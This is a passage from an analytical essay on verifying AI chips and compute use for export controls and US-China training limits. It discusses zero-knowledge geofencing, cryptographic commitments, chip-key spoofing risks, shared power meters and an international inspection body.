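A yes-or-no answer can reveal even less. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* proposes using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, to prove that a machine is inside an approved zone without giving its coordinates. The document is a draft with no official standing at the IETF, which develops internet standards. The proof would also depend on an accurate location reading. If the approved zone included Johor, a chip in Shanghai could pass the check by using a satellite antenna in Johor.

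The auditor should fix the permitted questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a chip's precise location. If each question halves the possible area, 20 of them can narrow a million map squares down to one. A single standing question, such as whether the chip is in Malaysia, avoids this.

For compute, a running total detects a small, steady excess sooner than a weekly margin does, but the auditor cannot calculate it from weekly yes-or-no answers. The auditor could instead ask the provider to calculate the total and report only whether it had passed the limit, which would detect the excess just as soon.

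The auditor would then depend on the provider's arithmetic. A cryptographic commitment can reduce this dependence. Each week, the provider would send the auditor a short code calculated from its total and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the total, but the provider cannot later produce a different total that matches it. If the auditor opened a case in June, the provider would have to disclose the totals it had committed to in March. The provider could still commit to a false total, so the auditor would need to check some weeks against bills or power readings.

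Yes-or-no answers also disadvantage honest customers, because they hide the shared pattern that reveals a biased meter. The auditor would see only that several customers had gone over their limits and might question each of them.

### When neither side trusts the other's chipmaker

BIS can rely on Nvidia's keys because Nvidia is subject to US law. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to monitor chips in the other's country, including some made by the other's manufacturers. Neither side could simply accept those manufacturers' keys.

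A chipmaker could keep a copy of each chip's key. If Huawei did so on Beijing's orders, a small computer at a declared site could respond in place of 10,000 chips while the real ones trained a forbidden model somewhere else. American inspectors would see the right signatures and delays. China would have a similar worry about Nvidia, and would also fear that the monitoring software was collecting secrets or could disable the chips.

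Timing a chip's replies would help less here than it does with smuggling. A chip smuggled from Johor to Shanghai travels thousands of kilometres, but a government that wanted to hide chips could move them to a building 20 km away, which would add only 0.2 ms to the reply time over fibre. The inspectors would need to count chips in person, seal the racks and return without much warning.

Inspectors would also need measuring equipment that both they and the host trusted. The inspectors would want to know that the host had not altered a meter, and the host would want to know that the meter was not secretly collecting other information. The inspectors could deliver 30 identical power meters, and the host could take apart 29 chosen at random and install the last one. If one meter contained a hidden transmitter, there would be only a 1 in 30 chance that it was the one installed. If two or more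 did, the host would be certain to open at least one. The host would still have to recognise the transmitter, which is realistic in a power meter with a few dozen parts but not in a chip with billions of transistors. To detect tampering by the host, the inspectors could seal the meter after installation and check the seal on each visit.

Inspectors could calculate a site's computing capacity from trusted meters and a count of its chips. The host could then declare jobs that account for that capacity, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them on a computer both sides had examined. The host's raw data would not need to leave the country. The Fleet Intelligence agent already has an offline mode that writes its readings to local files, which a host could inspect before handing them over. But its attestation depends on Nvidia's verification service, so the two sides would need a jointly run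 verifier.

An international body could choose the samples, maintain the equipment and keep the declarations, so no country would have to give its records directly to a rival. It would have more reason to report a violation than a chipmaker or host government would, but it could enter only the sites that its members opened to it. To find a secret data centre of undeclared chips, it would depend on the same customs records, electricity data and tips that help to find smuggled chips, and on whatever national intelligence agencies chose to share.
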